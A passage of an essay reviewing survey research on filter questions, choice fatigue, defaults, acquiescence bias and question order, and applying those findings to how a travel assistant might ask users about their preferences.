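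The loss is also uneven. By the Ghanaian figure, someone listed fifth would have about 9% fewer activities recorded than if they had been listed first. A ministry that relied on the survey would conclude that women and young people work less than they do.

### An assistant whose questions branch

A travel assistant can give its users the same motive. Suppose it asks whether anyone in the party has dietary needs, and a yes brings questions about which foods, how strictly, and whether to order a special meal on the flight. It then asks about mobility, with three more follow-ups. By the time it asks "Anything else I should know?", the traveller has learned that a yes leads to more questions and that "no special requirements" gets them the plan. Someone with a bad knee who would have liked a ground-floor room might well give that answer and get a room on the third floor.

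Applying these findings to assistants is an inference, because all of the experiments above used surveys. People lose nothing by denying in a survey that they bought shoes, whereas a traveller who denies a nut allergy could be in danger. People will therefore probably still report serious needs in a tedious dialogue, but they are more likely to deny milder ones. Those denials may not always matter. "No" can be a fair answer if it means that the person doesn't care enough about the room to discuss it, and the assistant then loses little by believing it. A "no" about a past job can't be read this way, because the person either held the job or didn't.

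The Ghanaian experiment suggests a further risk when one person answers for others. If the assistant asks about a family of five one by one, it may learn least about whoever comes last. A survey can shuffle the order to spread the lost information evenly across thousands of households, but for one family's holiday, shuffling only changes whom the assistant learns least about. It would be better to start with the person whose needs restrict the plan most.

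### Asking all the filters first

The obvious remedy is the grouped format, in which the assistant shows one list (diet, mobility, sleeping arrangements, travelling with children), lets the traveller tick what applies, and only then asks for details.

The grouped format has drawbacks in surveys. Kreuter and colleagues found that it led to more missing answers to the follow-ups. Clark-Fobia and colleagues saw why in 59 interviews using questions from the US spending survey. Some people could not remember having said yes, and others gave details of the wrong purchase. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred to deal with each item straight away. Three of the five who preferred the grouped format had reported purchases twice in it. Eckman says that grouping the filters across all topics is even more awkward, because people have to think about holidays, clothes and furniture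 and then return to each.

A similar trade-off appears when a survey asks about repeated events. In *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, Eckman and Kreuter (2018) asked 1,102 Germans about their past employers and homes. Some gave the total number first, while others described one and were then asked whether there was another. People reported more employers and homes when they gave the total first. The format with more accurate counts got worse details.

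Grouping the filter questions would probably cause fewer problems for an assistant than for a survey. The people Clark-Fobia and colleagues interviewed heard the questions read aloud and sometimes had to answer nearly 40 other filters before returning to an item. A traveller might see only five boxes, with the ticks still on the screen while giving the details. But grouping works by keeping people unaware of the follow-ups, and someone who uses the assistant every week will expect them.

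Another approach is to remove the reward for saying no. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* discusses questionnaires that require everyone to answer every item, even those that don't apply to them. A false no then saves no time, but people with nothing to report must answer as many questions as everyone else. It seems easier for an assistant to reduce the effort that follows a yes. Since the gap between formats was larger when the follow-ups were difficult, the assistant could ask only "Which foods should I avoid?" and choose the airline meal itself.

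## Long runs of choices in surveys and car orders

A travel assistant can also learn what someone wants by showing two hotels at a time and asking which is better. Studies of long runs of choices seem to conflict. In online surveys, people's thirtieth choice reflects their preferences about as well as their second. But people ordering a car or filling in a ballot rely more on the easy option after many or difficult decisions. All these studies test whether people put in less effort after making many choices. The car and ballot studies also show that making many choices changes what people end up with, but they don't show that the result suits them less.

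### Thirty choices between candidates

In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between options described by several features, and the researcher varies the features at random. This lets the researcher work out how much each feature matters without asking. The usual measure is the change in the probability of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the others:

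effect = average P(chosen, feature has value A) − average P(chosen, feature has value B)

If people choose 58% of the hotels with a pool and 42% of those without, the effect of a pool is 0.16. If 10% of people click at random, the effect shrinks by 10%, and so do the correlations with informants' reports. A falling effect is therefore a sign of falling attention.

In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Bansak, Hainmueller and two colleagues used this measure to find out how many choices people can cope with. *Beyond the breaking point*, which the same four published in 2019, used it to find out how many features people can cope with. For the 2019 experiment, they paid 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1.25 each to make 30 choices between two invented candidates for US president. Each worker saw between 4 and 20 features per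 candidate, always including education and party.

| Feature | Effect at first choice | Second | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |

About three quarters of the total drop for education, and five sixths of the drop for party, came between the first choice and the second. Tiredness is an unlikely reason, because people had made only one choice by then. Perhaps they study the first table closely because it is new, then read later ones more quickly. From the second choice to the thirtieth, the changes are within the margin of error. Education and party together accounted for 10.4% of the variation in choices at the start, 7.9% at the second choice and 7.5% at the end.

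Hardly any of the workers quit, so the results did not stay stable just because bored workers had left. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,613 members of a commercial survey panel and found the same pattern.

A stable effect doesn't prove that people were still weighing everything, because someone who gets bored and picks the same party every time keeps the effect of party high while ignoring the rest of the table. But that shortcut should have weakened the effects of the other features, and the effects of the candidates' age, military service and policy positions held up. Still, as in the Croatian survey, some people's choices could have become erratic even though the averages stayed stable.

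### More features in each choice

In the 2019 experiments, each respondent made 15 choices. The researchers always showed four features of interest and varied how much filler they added. For US Senate candidates, the filler was irrelevant information, such as the name of a famous relative. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the effect of a candidate belonging to the respondent's own party was 0.198 with no filler and never fell below 0.147 with up to 35 rows of filler. The figures for panel members were almost the same.

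The drop was larger for hotel rooms, where the filler consisted of things a guest might care about, such as pillow material. An ocean view instead of a mountain view raised the probability that people chose a room by 17.5 percentage points when the table had only the four main features, by 14.1 points with six more, and by 8.2 points with eighteen more. The effect of having to pay for internet access also fell by more than half.

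Bansak and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to the extra mental work, after checking that the filler told people nothing about the main features. But part of the decline for hotels could reflect sensible trade-offs. A guest who cares about pillows as well as the view will sometimes give up the view for better pillows, which lowers the effect of the view even if the guest reads every row. The pattern was very similar when people rated each room separately. This counts somewhat against the trade-off explanation, although people may also spread their ratings according to how much there is to judge. The candidate experiment is a better test because nobody has a reason to trade party for a famous relative, and the decline there was at most about a quarter.

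This suggests that a dozen comparisons of two hotels on four features might work better for the traveller planning a week in Portugal than three comparisons on twenty features. But four features might leave out the one that matters most, so an assistant would still need to know which to show.

### Ordering suits and cars

The survey respondents' choice of president had no real consequences for them, whereas *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) studied choices that cost people money. It reports one field experiment on custom-made suits and two on cars. Customers chose a product's features one at a time, and for each feature the firm suggested a default, the option that takes effect if the customer chooses nothing else.

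The researchers changed only the order of the decisions. Some customers began with the features that had the most options and worked down to those with the fewest, while others did the reverse. The order changed how likely people were to accept the default, which affected the design of the suits and both the design and the price of the cars. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012), a guide to the design of choices, notes that people took more defaults when they began with the features that had many options. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that the average difference in price was more than €1,500 per car.

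Both groups of customers made the same number of decisions, so the experiments show that hard decisions early on change the later ones. They don't establish whether twelve decisions are worse than three, or which group got the better car. At least one group must have bought something different from what it would have bought in the other order, but a default engine may be perfectly good.

Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, found the same effect of order in a randomised online experiment with 596 people. Those who started with the long lists accepted more defaults, but found the choices easier and were more satisfied with them. Figl and colleagues think the last few easy decisions affected people's impression of the whole process and made them less sceptical of the defaults. If an assistant had asked these people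 afterwards about the questions, they would not have reported a problem.

### Long ballots

American ballots can list many candidates and proposals. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used the fact that precincts in San Diego County vote on different numbers of local contests. Voters in neighbouring precincts can therefore reach the same statewide proposition after different numbers of decisions, for reasons unrelated to the proposition.

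Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain or to take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. Each additional place down the ballot reduced a proposition's favourable votes by 0.12%. This effect is tiny, but it can decide a close vote. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

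Texas has drawn the order of its propositions at random since 1986, and across 240 propositions up to 2015, the correlation between position and approval was −0.01. This differs from the San Diego result, but the two may be compatible. In San Diego, the whole block of propositions moved down the ballot because voters had more candidates to choose first. Texas usually votes on its propositions in years without major candidate races, so its voters are less tired when they reach them. Still, approval did not fall toward the bottom of the Texas list, as it should have if each decision reliably made the next one worse.

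### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly about the size of the effect. If survey respondents stopped paying attention at the rate found in San Diego, 0.12% for each earlier decision, about 3.4% of them would stop between the second choice and the thirtieth. If those people all clicked at random, the effect of party would fall from 0.238 to 0.230. The measured effect at the thirtieth choice was 0.233, with a standard error of 0.01. So the survey experiment rules out a collapse in attention but not a decline as small as the one on the ballots.

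The survey respondents were also paid, and many had plenty of practice, which probably helped. The researchers warn that people with little experience of online surveys, or less reason to pay attention, might do worse. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because the panel members had taken far fewer surveys than the Mechanical Turk workers and their choices held up as well. High stakes don't seem to protect people either, since the order of the questions swayed car buyers, who had much more to lose than someone earning $1.25.

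Familiarity is another possible explanation. Most Americans already have an opinion of the two parties, but few car buyers have one about gearboxes before they reach the dealership. California draws the order of candidates' names by lot, and data from 23,000 local elections there show that a name's position matters more when information about the candidates is harder to get, and less when paying attention is more worthwhile. The Texan results count against this explanation, because the propositions there are often technical amendments to the state constitution, which voters presumably know little about.

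There is stronger evidence that the number of options matters, because Levav and colleagues and Figl and colleagues found that changing only when the long lists appeared changed what people did. The survey respondents always chose between just two candidates. In other experiments, the number of options also had an effect: people booking a trip looked through more of ten hotels after choosing among five flights than after choosing among fifteen hire cars.

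A bored survey respondent has no default to accept and must still click on one of two candidates, so they can save only the time it takes to read the table. Their random clicks weaken the measured effects without favouring either candidate. A car buyer who gives up reading can accept the firm's default, and a voter can abstain or vote for the status quo. People probably turn to these options sooner than they start clicking at random. None of these experiments tests that directly. A direct test would add a default to half of the choices in a long conjoint experiment and compare the two halves.

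I tentatively think long lists combined with a default explain more of the pattern than pay or practice does. An assistant that asks users to choose between two hotels twelve times is closer to the survey, while one that shows forty hotels with one already selected is closer to the car order.

### The dispute over willpower

*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), a conference summary of research by Levav and colleagues, explains their results by proposing that judging options uses up a limited mental resource, much as exercise tires a muscle. On this account, buyers use too much of it early because they treat each decision almost as if it were the last, and they have too little left for later decisions, even simple ones. Polman and Vohs (2016) cite car buyers' growing use of defaults as evidence of such "decision fatigue", along with a finding that schoolchildren do worse in exams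 held later in the day.

Laboratory experiments once seemed to support this. In four of them, some people chose among consumer goods or college courses while others only thought about the same options. Those who had chosen then showed less physical stamina, gave up sooner and did less arithmetic.

Large replications have since undermined the general theory. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people to see whether a task that requires self-control makes people worse at the next one, and found an average effect close to zero. In 2021, Vohs herself led a project with about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The people in these projects did not make long runs of choices, so choosing may still be tiring. But there is now much less reason to believe that people have a store of willpower that choosing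 could drain.

The effect of order on car purchases doesn't depend on that theory, since it came from comparing customers who got the questions in different orders. But the effect needs a new explanation. One possible explanation comes from Wilcox and Song (2011), who argue in *Discrepant Fluency in Self-customization* that people judge each decision against the difficulty they have come to expect. When a decision feels easier than expected, they mistake the ease for liking the product.

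In one of their experiments, 113 students configured a laptop in two rounds of seven features. In the first round, some students started with premium features and decided which to reject, while the others started with basic features and decided which to upgrade. Deciding what to reject took longer. In the second round, everyone started with basic features. Students who had done the harder task first chose 4.1 upgrades on average, compared with 3.2 for the others. The gap disappeared among students who had been told that most people found the second round easier.

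This fits poorly with the idea that willpower is a store that runs down. The basic version was the default in the second round, and the students who had done more work departed from it more often. A remark about how other people found the task also seems unlikely to refill the store. However, the experiment doesn't explain why car buyers moved towards the default after long lists. They may have formed a habit of accepting the default when there were fifty colours to compare, and kept to it when there were four gear knobs.

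What an assistant should do depends on the explanation. If people run out of a mental resource, a break should help, so the assistant could ask the remaining questions the next day. If they have got into the habit of accepting suggestions, they may still accept them the next day, so it would be better to change how the question looks or drop the suggestion.

### When an assistant recommends an answer

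Many assistants recommend an option with each question, and the user can accept it with one tap. This makes answering easier, but it also lets the traveller answer without weighing the options, as the car buyer could. The tap doesn't show the assistant whether the traveller considered the other options.

People can go along with a default even when they aren't tired. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes a railway that began adding a seat reservation to online bookings unless the customer unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%. Neither figure shows how many passengers wanted a reserved seat, because before the change some who would have liked one probably didn't bother to add it, and afterwards some who didn't care left the box ticked.

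People may accept a default to save effort, because they read it as advice, or because giving it up feels like a loss. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues list these reasons in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* and argue that accepting a default takes less thought than choosing the same option unprompted. In three experiments and a field study with a car manufacturer, they found that an accepted default had less influence on people's next choices than an option they had picked themselves. They also cite evidence that people who accept a default have a stronger desire to switch later. So an accepted default seems to be weaker evidence of what someone wants, even if they could have refused it.

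A small calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose an assistant recommends one of four hotels, and 40% of travellers would prefer that hotel if they compared all four. Let f be the share who accept without looking, and assume that they have the same tastes as everyone else. The probability that someone who accepts really prefers the hotel is

0.4 / (f + (1 − f) × 0.4)

At the first question, when everyone is still comparing, f is 0 and the probability is 100%. If f rises to 20%, the probability falls to 77%. If f reaches 50%, the probability is 57%, and 70% of travellers accept the recommendation. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that the hotel suits most people, although it is the first choice of only 40%. A refusal remains good evidence in this model, because only people who compared the hotels refuse.

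The error can also compound. If the traveller absent-mindedly accepts a large beach hotel, the assistant may infer a taste for resorts and recommend a resort restaurant next. If the traveller accepts that too, the assistant has two pieces of evidence for a preference that came from its own suggestions. This resembles agreeing to whatever someone proposes, although the traveller doesn't have to say anything.

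Yet removing the recommendation could make the trip worse. In the example, a traveller who has stopped reading gets their preferred hotel 40% of the time by accepting the recommendation. If they had to click one of the four hotels at random, they would get it only 25% of the time. The default gives a tired user a better plan for this week's trip, but it makes the assistant's estimate of their preferences less reliable, which does harm when the assistant uses that estimate to plan the next trip.

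Johnson and colleagues suggest testing a sample of people with no default and no time pressure, then making their most common choice the default. An assistant could do this by occasionally asking a question without a recommendation. Comparing those answers with the usual ones would also give an estimate of f, and the assistant could check whether f rises during a dialogue.

The order of the questions is easier to change. On the evidence from suits and cars, the assistant should begin with questions that have two or three possible answers and leave the long lists until later. That conflicts with the case for asking the most important questions first if the most important one is which of forty hotels to book. In that case, the assistant could ask simple questions about price and location to narrow the forty to a few before it shows any hotels, then offer those few without marking a favourite.

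## Yes-no wording and question order

"Shall I book the aisle seat?" makes yes the easy answer, whether the assistant asks it first or twelfth. Experiments on wording and order mostly keep the number of questions fixed, change how a question is phrased or what comes just before it, and check whether the answers change. They therefore test whether answers can go wrong without the burden of a long dialogue. If that happens often, asking fewer questions won't be enough to keep an assistant's understanding of its user's preferences accurate.

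### Agreeing with opposite statements

Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving opposite statements to two randomly chosen groups. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe one such test, which Schuman and Presser published in 1981. One group had to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. The other group had to agree or disagree that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with the first statement ought to disagree with the second, so those two shares should match, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

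A simple model turns this gap into a share of people who say yes regardless. If a share a agree with anything and everyone else answers truthfully, then

a = 59.6% − 43.2% = 16.4%

Of the remaining 83.6%, about 52% blame individuals. A pollster who used only the first statement would have reported 60%. The model is crude because it assumes that everyone takes a side and that people treat the two statements as exact opposites.

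In 1974 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, gave some people an agree-disagree item about women in politics and asked others to choose between two positions. The wording changed the answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the result generally replicated in 1982.

The most extensive recent test is in Hill and Roberts's *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025). They asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in surveys in the United States and China, and randomly gave people either the original statement or its negation. On 52 of the 53, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with the original statement than when it meant rejecting the negation. Some gaps were large. When the statement said that the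 FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, 64% endorsed the claim, but only 22% did so by rejecting a statement that he had not. Among Americans, the gap almost disappeared on whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon, perhaps because most people had already made up their minds.

Some of these gaps may have come from misreading, since people make more mistakes when they have to reject a negative statement. The quality of the respondents also mattered. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a partial replication of the experiment on two online panels in 2025. On the panel that Hill and Roberts had used for their American survey, the average gap was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 15 originally. On the other panel, which had better respondents, it was about 5.

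### Answers that fit the question

A survey can also ask about something directly, with answers that describe it, instead of asking whether people agree with a statement about it. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. In one, people said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one random group said whether they agreed that doctors "usually" do this, and another said whether they agreed that doctors "rarely" do.

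Asking the same people twice let the researchers separate three influences on an answer, which are the person's opinion, the format and chance. In simplified notation, their model is

answer = h × systematic part + random error

systematic part = v × opinion + m × format

Reliability (h²) is the share of the variation in answers that is not random. Validity (v²) is the share of that non-random variation that comes from people's opinions rather than the question's format. Multiplying the two gives the question's quality, the share of all the variation that reflects what people think. For the item on discussing treatment, the "usually" statement had a reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.62, so its quality was 0.37. The question that asked how often had a quality of 0.74.

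The table shows the range of average quality across the three questions in each experiment and the versions of each format.

| Topic | Countries | Answers specific to the question | Agree-disagree or true-untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and patients | 14 | 0.21–0.76 | 0.18–0.48 |
| One's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

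The low figure of 0.21 comes from a question about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. People can hardly know this, and better answer options can't give them an opinion they don't have. On that question the "usually" statement did better, at 0.48. In almost every other comparison the specific answers did better, including when both formats came at the same point in the interview. Finer agree-disagree scales had lower quality, which fell in the last experiment from around 0.45 with five points to between 0.21 and 0.32 with eleven.

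These differences are large enough to matter for prediction. Measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the answers' quality. If a perfectly measured opinion correlated at 0.50 with some later choice, answers with a quality of 0.74 would correlate with that choice at about 0.43, and answers with a quality of 0.37 at about 0.30. This assumes that the question format doesn't itself affect the later choice. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* cautions that agreement formats can inflate endorsement, but the evidence is less clear on how acquiescence affects the link between answers and other outcomes.

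Saris and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to acquiescence. Some people may use "disagree strongly" to express an extreme position, and others to express certainty. Disagreement is also ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that their health is good may mean that it is excellent or that it is bad. A traveller who says no to "Shall I book a hotel near the centre?" may want one by the beach, or may plan to stay with a cousin. Asking "Where would you like to stay?" avoids this ambiguity, so it helps even with users who never say yes without thinking.

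### Why people say yes

Saris and colleagues list three explanations for acquiescence, each with some support. Agreeable people may say yes to avoid friction. Others may defer to an interviewer or researcher who seems to have higher status and to believe the statement. Krosnick's explanation is that people considering a claim tend to think first of reasons why it might be true, and those who want to save effort stop there.

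Hill and Roberts found similar levels of acquiescence on factual questions when they offered money for correct answers. That counts against low effort as the only cause, although money can't help people who don't know the answer. The comparison between the two panels suggests that effort does matter, since the panel with more careless and dishonest respondents had more than twice the acquiescence.

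Earlier research had found that less educated people agree more. Hill and Roberts first reported the same, but their survey vendor had entered a code of −3105 for 14 people with no recorded education, and the analysis had treated it as a real value. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to agree most. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* tested whether well-educated people were deferring to researchers on half-remembered details and found little sign of it. The reversed pattern appeared again on the lower-quality panel, but the better panel showed no link between education and agreement. Inattentive people and people who had lied about their degrees probably caused the pattern, and attention checks did not fully remove them.

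A traveller has little reason to invent a doctorate, so the figure of 5 points may be a better guide to an assistant's users than 15. But online surveys have no interviewer to please or defer to, and users might want to please or defer to an assistant that chats politely and seems to know about airlines. Deferring can also be sensible, since someone who assumes that the assistant has compared the legroom has a good reason to accept the aisle seat. Their yes then shows that they trust the assistant, but is only weak evidence that they like aisles.

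The long telephone interviews and the review of satisficing described earlier gave little support to the idea, implied by Krosnick's account, that people agree more as they get tired. Acquiescence seems to depend more on the wording and the person than on how many questions came before. But unlike agreeing with a survey statement, agreeing to an assistant's proposal gets something done. Car buyers did accept more defaults after long lists of options, so the survey results may understate how often a tired user agrees to a proposal.

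### What a yes is worth

Suppose that the assistant has no idea whether the traveller wants an aisle seat, so the odds are even, and that people who think about the question answer wrongly 5% of the time. If everyone thinks about it, a yes is 19 times as likely from someone who wants the aisle as from someone who doesn't (0.95 against 0.05). Now suppose that 30% of answers are yes regardless. Then

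P(yes, if they want the aisle) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.965

P(yes, if they don't) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335

The likelihood ratio for a yes falls from 19 to about 2.9, so a yes now means a 74% chance that the traveller wants the aisle, down from 95%. A no is still 19 times as likely from someone who doesn't want the aisle (0.665 against 0.035), because only people who thought about the question say no.

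Thirty per cent is a pessimistic assumption for most questions. The table also includes the 5% from the better panel and the 16.4% from the crime statements.

| Answers that are yes regardless | Odds a yes supplies | Chance that a yes is right | Chance that a no is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 9.8 to 1 | 91% | 95% |
| 16.4% | 4.7 to 1 | 82% | 95% |
| 30% | 2.9 to 1 | 74% | 95% |

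Assistants usually propose what they already think is likely, which hides the problem. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that the traveller wants the aisle, and the traveller says yes. If the assistant ignores the chance that the traveller would have said yes regardless, it becomes 98% sure. If 30% of answers are yes regardless of preference, it should be only 87% sure. The traveller will usually be happy with the seat anyway, so the assistant gets few complaints that would show how little it learned from the answer. Similarly, a user may accept a finished reply without preferring it.

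Asking the same question again helps only if the automatic yeses don't come from the same people both times. If each answer has its own 30% chance of being an automatic yes, two yeses raise the probability that the traveller has the preference to 89%. If 30% of people say yes to everything, two yeses raise it only to 76%. A second question about the opposite option works much better. A traveller who says yes to the aisle and no to the window almost certainly wants the aisle. If they say yes to both, neither answer means much. But asking about the same seat twice is tedious, and it could sound as if the assistant wasn't listening.

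This seems to conflict with the evidence on filter questions, where "no" was the less trustworthy answer and a check against records gave less support for acquiescence. The difference may be which answer saves effort. People have a reason to say no when yes leads to four more questions, and a reason to say yes when that gets the seat booked and no leads to "Which seat would you like, then?"

An experiment on income, which Kalton and Schuman also describe, fits this idea. Some people heard a rising series of questions ("Is it more than $5,000?", then $7,500 and so on up to $25,000) that stopped at the first no. Others heard the same figures in falling order, stopping at the first yes. An income of $15,000 or more was reported by 37.5% of people in the rising version and 63.7% in the falling version. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this, because each additional yes in the rising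 version would have raised the reported income. People may have given whichever answer ended the series, or stayed close to the first figure they heard. An assistant that asks about a budget by starting with "More than €500?" and working upwards could get too low a figure for either reason.

### How one question changes the next

Survey researchers often explain question-order effects by consistency or contrast. Consistency means that people make a later answer agree with an earlier one. In an experiment from the early Cold War, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first been asked about letting American reporters into communist countries. In polls that David Moore analysed in 2002, Bill Clinton's and Al Gore's honesty ratings were closer together when each man was rated after the other. Contrast pushes answers apart, as when a €140 room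 seems cheap after a question about a €300 one.

Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on driving that produced something like contrast. When a question about driving standards in general came first, 34% of people said that standards were lower than they used to be. When it followed a question about younger drivers, only 27% said so. The whole change came from people aged 45 or over, among whom the difference was 12 points. They may have taken "driving standards in general" to mean everybody else's because they had just given their opinion of young drivers.

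The answers about younger drivers were the same in either order, and a pair of questions on abortion showed the same pattern. This suggests asking a general question before a specific one. If the assistant asks "How did you like the hotel's breakfast?" and then "How did you like the hotel?", the traveller may leave breakfast out of the second answer. The reverse order seems to have no drawback. However, another experiment of this type had a contrary result, and many researchers have looked for order effects and found none, even between closely related questions. In early results, the effect on the abortion questions also disappeared when unrelated questions separated them.

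Earlier questions can also improve later answers. In an American survey of crime victims, a random half of the adults first answered a long series of questions about neighbourhood safety, the police and crime in the news. They reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The extra reports were mostly of less serious incidents, which people easily forget, and analysts concluded that the earlier questions had led to better reporting. They couldn't rule out that some people were trying to give the answers they thought the interviewer wanted, and nobody checked the extra reports against records.

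If the analysts were right, asking more questions about crime improved people's answers by helping them remember more. Similarly, a traveller who has just described their last holiday might remember that street noise kept them awake and ask for a quiet room. But a long list of similar questions can make answers worse. In a British readership survey that went through a list of newspapers and magazines, weeklies had only three quarters as many reported readers when they came last as when they came first. Each further title was mostly one more thing to say yes or no to, and did little to help people remember what they had read.

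### The first option, and the missing one

The order of options within a question also affects answers, though usually not much. Kalton and Schuman report that respondents slightly favour the first option in written lists. The evidence is mixed when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Respondents favoured the last option in some early experiments, order had a negligible effect in others, and in four experiments from 1978 respondents favoured the first option by only about 2%.

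Krosnick's idea that people take the first acceptable option would explain why they favour early options in written lists. A reader considers the first hotel with nothing to compare it to, thinks of reasons to like it and may not read the fourth one carefully. A listener can't stop to think about the first option while the interviewer is still reading out the others, and remembers the last one best. Users might therefore choose a different hotel when an assistant reads the list aloud than when it shows the same list on a screen.

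The choice of options can matter far more than their order. Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five options, and 59.1% of them picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Among those who answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave a comparable answer. Chances for advancement was the choice of 17.2% of people who got the card, but made up only 1.8% of the free answers. Nearly 60% of the free answers fitted none of the five options, yet almost everyone who got the card chose one of them.

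Even after the researchers rebuilt the list from what people had said, it covered only 58% of the free answers. They argue that answers to a well-made list are sometimes more valid than free ones, and people don't always think of everything that matters to them unaided. Still, if an assistant offers "beach, museums or hiking" to someone who is going to Portugal for the food, that person may well answer "beach" and never mention the food.

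### Good and bad questions in a web search

A bad question from an assistant may affect how people treat the next one. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested this with a search engine and 89 paid participants, who completed 241 search sessions. Each participant chose from a few tasks, such as gathering information about the city of Bellevue in Washington. One group searched without clarifying questions. The other saw a question above the results after each search and could click an answer or ignore it.

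The researchers wrote questions by hand at three levels of quality, and people in a pilot study confirmed the levels. For the Bellevue task, a good question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five. A middling one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and offered "No, Bellevue in Washington" as an answer. A bad one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked an answer to about a quarter of the bad questions and nearly two thirds of the others. The middling question is a yes-no question built on a wrong guess, and it may have worked because its "no" answer also named the right Bellevue.

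The order of good and bad questions varied at random. When a good question followed another good one, people on average spent 31 seconds on the results page and saved 1.5 results, compared with 18 seconds and 0.8 results when it followed a bad one. So an earlier bad question seems to have reduced later engagement.

A good question later in the session undid some of the harm. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each search task.

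| What the session contained | Satisfaction | Found the questions helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Bad question, later another bad one | 2.97 | 48% |
| Bad question, later a good one | 3.04 | 56% |
| Good question, later a bad one | 3.28 | 64% |
| Good question, later another good one | 3.33 | 65% |
| Good questions only, others hidden | 3.65 | 72% |

People who saw no questions gave an average rating of 3.33, so bad questions were worse than none. Satisfaction recovered by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance given how widely individual ratings varied. The number of saved results rose more clearly, from 4.9 to 5.9 per session. Zou and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the group without questions, so the differences between sequences are only trends. The rows also overlap, because a session with several questions could count towards more than one.

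Showing only the good questions led to the highest satisfaction and the best results. These sessions averaged 3.0 correct results in 90 seconds. Sessions that included good questions but always showed a question, whatever its quality, averaged 2.5 in 109 seconds. Since hiding the weaker questions also meant asking fewer, this comparison can't show whether the improvement came from better questions or fewer of them. Other sessions give limited evidence that asking fewer questions doesn't help if the remaining ones are bad. When the system showed only bad questions, people also saw fewer, but their satisfaction was just 3.00.

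Zou and colleagues measured behaviour, search results and satisfaction, but did not report whether the answers people clicked were accurate. The tasks also told people what to look for, so the questions weren't about their own preferences. The study is evidence that bad questions make people put less effort into what follows, but it doesn't show whether a user who has just dismissed a question about a hospital in New York will answer the next one wrongly.

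The researchers trained a model to predict whether a person would click an answer to the next question, and it was right 75.5% of the time. Always or never predicting a click would have been right about 50% of the time. Without data on how long the person's mouse had hovered over earlier questions, the model's accuracy fell to 51.7%. A travel assistant could likewise treat a skipped question as a warning sign and choose the next one more carefully. But a click only shows that the person answered, and people can click carelessly.

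### Rewording the question about the seat

Adding "or not" to "Shall I book the aisle seat?" would probably change little. Kalton and Schuman report that token alternatives like this generally have small effects, while naming a real alternative often changes the answers a lot. "Aisle or window?" is therefore the better question. The European experiments also support it, because its answers describe the seat.

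Balanced wording doesn't guarantee that people pay attention, though. In the pessimistic example, with half of travellers wanting each seat, the yes-no question gets the right answer 81.5% of the time on average. If the 30% who weren't thinking now pick a seat at random, "Aisle or window?" also gets 81.5% right. But the errors no longer favour the assistant's guess, so it won't become more and more confident in its own suggestion. Accuracy improves only if some people who would have said yes automatically stop to think, which seems likely when they can't just say yes.

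A "no preference" option lets users who have no preference say so. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that almost nobody had heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was an explicit option. In the seat question, if the 30% of users who weren't thinking all chose "no preference", the remaining answers would be 95% accurate, and the assistant could choose freely for the users who had no preference.

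But people with a mild preference may take that option too. Offering a middle position increased its share by 10 to 20 percentage points in one set of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another, and some of those people would otherwise have taken a side. The option also doesn't eliminate acquiescence. On the better of the two online panels, wording had the strongest effect when "Not sure" was among the answers. The option probably works best next to two named alternatives, because nobody can simply agree.

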